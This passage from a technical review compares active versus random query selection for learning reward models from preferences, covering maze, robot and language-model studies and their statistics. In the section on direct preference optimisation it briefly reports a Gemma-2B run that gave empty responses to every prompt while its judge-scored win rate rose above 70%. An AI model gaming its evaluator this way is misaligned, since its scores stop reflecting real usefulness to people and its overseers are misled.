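Choosing by vote variance gave no gain with human labels. Six people each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and the program then chose 15 of each person's answers, either at random or by vote variance. Random choice gave slightly better agents for four of the six people and averaged about two points higher. Agents trained on the true reward scored 134.6. When the program chose from all 600 answers together, the two methods scored 122.5 and 122.6. Shin and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the small pools, which fits Clarke's third problem.

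### Better questions or a better learner

The most careful statistics come from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which introduces PreferenceEKF, a method that builds a committee without training several networks. It lets the network's weights vary along only 200 directions and keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over their positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, updates the distribution after each label. The program can then draw any number of committee members from the distribution, and Zhou and Biyik used 100.

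Zhou and Biyik compared it with four other ways of building a committee, testing each with random queries and with queries chosen by information gain. They used 12 control tasks, with 12 runs per task. Every learner started with eight labels and asked for 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program gave the answers, and 5–15% of them were wrong. After each label, they measured how much probability the reward model gave to the right answers on 3,000 held-out comparisons. Their final measure is the area under that learning curve, so a method scores higher if it learns sooner.

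| Committee | Gain from active queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

This is good evidence that an ensemble can choose better questions than random selection, even with only 68 labels. The much larger pool may explain why the ensemble succeeded here when Clarke's did not on CartPole. However, the measure can't be converted into a number of labels saved.

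The ensemble also had the most room to improve. When both methods used active queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher. Active selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so even with random queries it must have scored about 0.04 higher than the active ensemble. Switching to a better learner therefore raised the score more than choosing better queries did, and PreferenceEKF also trained about five times faster. For someone with an ensemble and a limited label budget, improving the reward model is worth trying before tuning the selection score.

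Zhou and Biyik found that information gain was the best score overall for choosing queries, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy did not help PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling, the two strongest learners. Vote variance's slight advantage in Shin and colleagues' tests was measured by scoring agents, not reward models.

Zhou and Biyik then trained agents on the reward models. Despite the differences between the models, all the methods produced agents of similar quality, which did as well as agents trained on the true reward or slightly worse. As in the maze study, the advantage seen with simulated answers did not carry over to people. When a crowd of human annotators supplied the labels, no method's active version beat its random version. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single person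 can't represent.

### What each question covers

Another recent test found only a small gain from choosing uncertain pairs. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to balance the different preferences of several teachers. In one experiment with a running robot, each simulated teacher answered 300 comparisons. One version of the system drew pairs uniformly at random, and another chose the pairs with the highest entropy from a pool ten times larger than it needed. The entropy version stayed slightly ahead over five runs.

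Entropy is also high for near-ties, so this did not test committee disagreement. The random baseline was also strong. All the clips came from an early phase in which the agent explored for variety, so even a uniform draw covered many kinds of behaviour.

Clip length made a bigger difference. The agent learned faster at first from clips of one or 35 steps, but clips of 50 steps overtook them and kept improving its performance. Adikari and colleagues conclude that how much behaviour a query covers matters more than which clips it shows. But they measured their budget in queries, and longer clips take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Once clips were long enough to follow, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length. If people's time is the main constraint, a test should count hours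 as well as labels.

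## Tests against random queries for language models

A reward model for a chatbot usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict a huge amount of text. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train it further (fine-tune it) on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Committee members therefore tend to be copies of one pretrained model and may share its mistakes. A full committee also takes a lot of computation, since five copies of a model with nine billion parameters have 45 billion in total. But the program has far more queries to choose from. A language model can write 100 responses to a prompt, which form 4,950 pairs, and the program can also choose the prompts.

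### A committee of fine-tuned language models

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports the most direct test of a committee in this setting. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 existing comparisons in which people had judged machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, and revealed each judgment only when the program selected that comparison. Every committee member was a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model with its own randomly initialized final layer, and training adjusted all the layers. Each member trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

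For each of 4,096 labels, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. Gleave and Irving tried two rules that used the committee. Maximum variance picked the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Thompson sampling chose a member at random and picked the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. Gleave and Irving also tried picking the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Over five runs, none of these rules significantly beat random queries. By Gleave and Irving's count, a similar committee had saved labels in about three quarters of the 2017 robot and Atari tasks.

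No rule for choosing queries had much room to show an advantage, because a model of this size agreed with people's choices only 62% of the time even after training on all 92,858 comparisons.

In a second test, Gleave and Irving checked the committee's uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and drew synthetic labels from its predictions, so they knew the true probability of every answer. They then trained committees on part of the data and compared the members' variance on each pair with the committee's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so variance accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. The committee's average predictions were well calibrated, and summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time, but the committee was poor at separating model uncertainty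 from label noise.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the result stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately but did not test such a committee, so their explanation is still a conjecture. They also extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, which is practical only if each member is very small.

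### Small heads on a shared model

Later work has mostly kept the single pretrained model and built the committee from small networks on top of it. The language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each small network, called a head, converts that list into a reward. The language model runs only once for all the heads. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put 100 heads on a model with nine billion parameters, which increased its size by well under 5%.

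Heads trained on the same labels can end up making the same predictions, so each of these 100 heads adds the outputs of two networks, one trained and one fixed at its random starting weights. Where there are many labels, the trained network learns to cancel out the fixed one, and the heads agree. Where there are few, the fixed networks keep the heads' predictions different. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a simpler method with ten heads, penalising each for moving away from its own random starting weights. Both designs are epistemic neural networks, which can give many different predictions for one input to represent model uncertainty. They make the heads more varied but don't prevent every shared mistake. If the pretrained model represents two different responses with almost the same list of numbers, the heads will have difficulty distinguishing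 them.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) returned to human comparisons of summaries in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, using a committee of small networks on a frozen language model. Information gain alone picked redundant comparisons, the same problem Clarke had with large batches. Their rule adds a score for variety, which is high when a prompt is unlike the others in the pool and has few labelled prompts near it. The program updates this score after each pick, without needing a new label, so a batch can't fill up with near-copies.

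The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random queries on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles to reach the same prediction quality. This is the best evidence of a saving with real people's answers, although Melo and colleagues measured only the reward model and did not train a language model with it. The saving also can't be attributed to disagreement alone, because the rule's score for variety doesn't use a committee. Redundancy probably matters less in Gleave and Irving's result, because they drew 16 new candidates for every label.

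### Choosing between freshly written responses

The largest reported reductions in queries come from experiments in which a language model writes many responses and the program picks two for comparison. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each randomly chosen prompt. A simulator based on a larger model, Gemini Pro, compared the responses in place of people. It sampled each answer from its predicted probabilities, and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average. The researchers measured progress by having the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new responses and the simulator compare it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

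The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and pairs the responses they score highest. It matched the results of 30,000 random queries with about a tenth as many. Averaging over the heads probably doesn't explain the gain, because reward models with one head and with ten predicted individual answers about equally well after 40,000 queries.

Maximum variance, the rule closest to query by committee, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept querying responses that were already clearly poor. As in the game with two thresholds, a query can provide information without reducing the errors that matter.

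Asghari and colleagues, including some members of the same team, then used maximum variance to choose queries while training the language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the program picked the pair with the most disagreement out of the 120 possible. A simulator again supplied the labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000.

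Only part of this tenfold saving comes from selection. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original language model before training, whereas the new one updated both models after every 64 labels. The proper control updated its models in the same way but picked two of the 16 responses at random. It already did much better than the conventional system, so the saving from selection is less than tenfold. Selection added a further gain, which Asghari and colleagues show only as learning curves. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, which requires extending the conventional system's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

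One of their examples suggests why selection might help. The model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Of the pairs of responses it produced, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral." had the highest. A preference between the first two reveals almost nothing about which sentiment is right. If random draws often produce such pairs, a rule can save labels just by avoiding them, much as active selection did on Clarke's lava grid.

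Pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality may be more useful for training a language model than the most uncertain pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and a large language model judge the selected pair. Their committee was a set of small heads on a frozen model. The best selection rules favored a large difference in predicted quality, and beat both random selection and choosing the pairs with the widest uncertainty. With as little as a sixth of the labels, they matched or beat static methods of building a dataset. This is almost the opposite of Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties, but the goal here is to train a language model, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad response gives it a strong example to learn from.

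In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) report a gain over the same number of randomly chosen pairs for a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters. They estimated uncertainty with a normal distribution around the last layer's weights instead of an ensemble. Their rule pairs the response that looks best with a strong rival, a response that makes the outcome uncertain, or one that balances the two aims. An existing reward model supplied the labels.

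After 1,400 labels, the best of five settings predicted 59.7% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With three runs each, this gap is about 2.0 standard deviations, just short of the 2.3 needed for significance, and picking the best setting inflates it. With 3,500 labels the gap was larger, 63.5% against 54.9%, but that was a single run. The random baseline also scored lower than it had with 1,400 labels, so part of the gap may come from the baseline training badly.

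### Active selection without a committee

The strongest recent evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made each response. The rule therefore favours pairs on which the model already has a clear preference. Because it doesn't use a committee, the paper tests active selection in general, not query by committee.

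Oh and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on data for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges were three reward models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers gave both methods the same number of labels and did three runs for each combination of model, data and judge. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

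Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection in the other ten. With the GPT-5 judges, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by as much as 85% to 66%. Excluding labelling, active selection took 20.2 times as long per cycle (181 seconds against nine).

Active selection prevented a collapse in one model, Gemma-2B, during training for harmlessness. With random selection, the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, but it hardly changed with active selection. In one Gemma-2B run, the model was giving empty responses to every sampled prompt by the end, while its win rate rose above 70%.

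The evidence for this protection is weak. The spread behind the 9.6-point fall is about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. On the instruction data, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with both active and random selection under one judge. Under another judge, a different model lost nine points with active selection and none with random selection.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on mathematics and physics questions. Its system, CoAct, samples eight answers to each question and measures how often the most common one appears. It requests labels for the questions whose answers vary most, and also for questions whose answers agree but that are unlike those the model is known to get right. GPT-5, with access to the correct answers, supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds. The main gains, of 8 to 13 percentage points, are relative to the untrained models,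 not to random selection.

CoAct also trains on questions that it writes and answers that it labels itself, which the random baseline lacked. An ablation without these extras isolates the effect of selection in Llama3-8B:

| Questions | Random selection | CoAct, selection only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
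| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Selection accounts for only 1.8 of the 9 points gained on GSM8K and for none of the gain on MATH. A simpler rule in the same study gives stronger evidence for active selection. It combined entropy with low confidence about which response was better, and the training was the same as for random selection. After four rounds, it beat random selection in five of six tests on two models, by 1 to 8 points. These figures have no error bars, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

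### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in what the program could choose and in who answered:

| Test | What the rule chose | Who answered | Gain over random selection with the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | One of 16 recorded comparisons | People | None significant |
| Melo and colleagues | Recorded comparisons, with varied prompts | People | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
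| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Two of 100 responses | Simulator | About 90% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Two of 16 responses | Simulator | Positive, shown only as curves |
| Cercola and colleagues | Two new responses | Reward model | 3.6 and 8.6 points of accuracy |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 | None consistent |
| Xu and colleagues, selection only | Questions | GPT-5 with correct answers | −0.1 to 3.9 points |

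A program that chooses from recorded comparisons can select only pairs that already exist. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that this may have understated the benefit of active learning. Picking the best of 16 recorded comparisons is also much less selective than picking one of 4,950 new pairs.

The simulators in the two Google DeepMind studies also make active learning easier because they use one fixed set of preferences and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes. Melo and colleagues put the rate of agreement among real labellers on such tasks at 60–75%. In the maze and robot tests, the advantage of active queries disappeared once people supplied the answers. A project that pays human labellers therefore can't count on a tenfold saving.

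The choice of queries matters less when the model is already good at the task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B started at 88% on GSM8K, and all the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another. Llama3-8B started at 24%, and the methods finished up to nine points apart. Oh and colleagues explain their own result similarly, arguing that modern models need little steering and produce responses varied enough for the models to learn well from random pairs.

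That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also drew responses from the model in training and still found a gain over random pairs. Their rule chose pairs on which 100 heads disagreed, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule chose pairs with large differences according to a single model. If that model is confidently wrong about what the judge prefers, the size of the difference doesn't reveal the error, but disagreement within a committee can, unless all the members make the same mistake.
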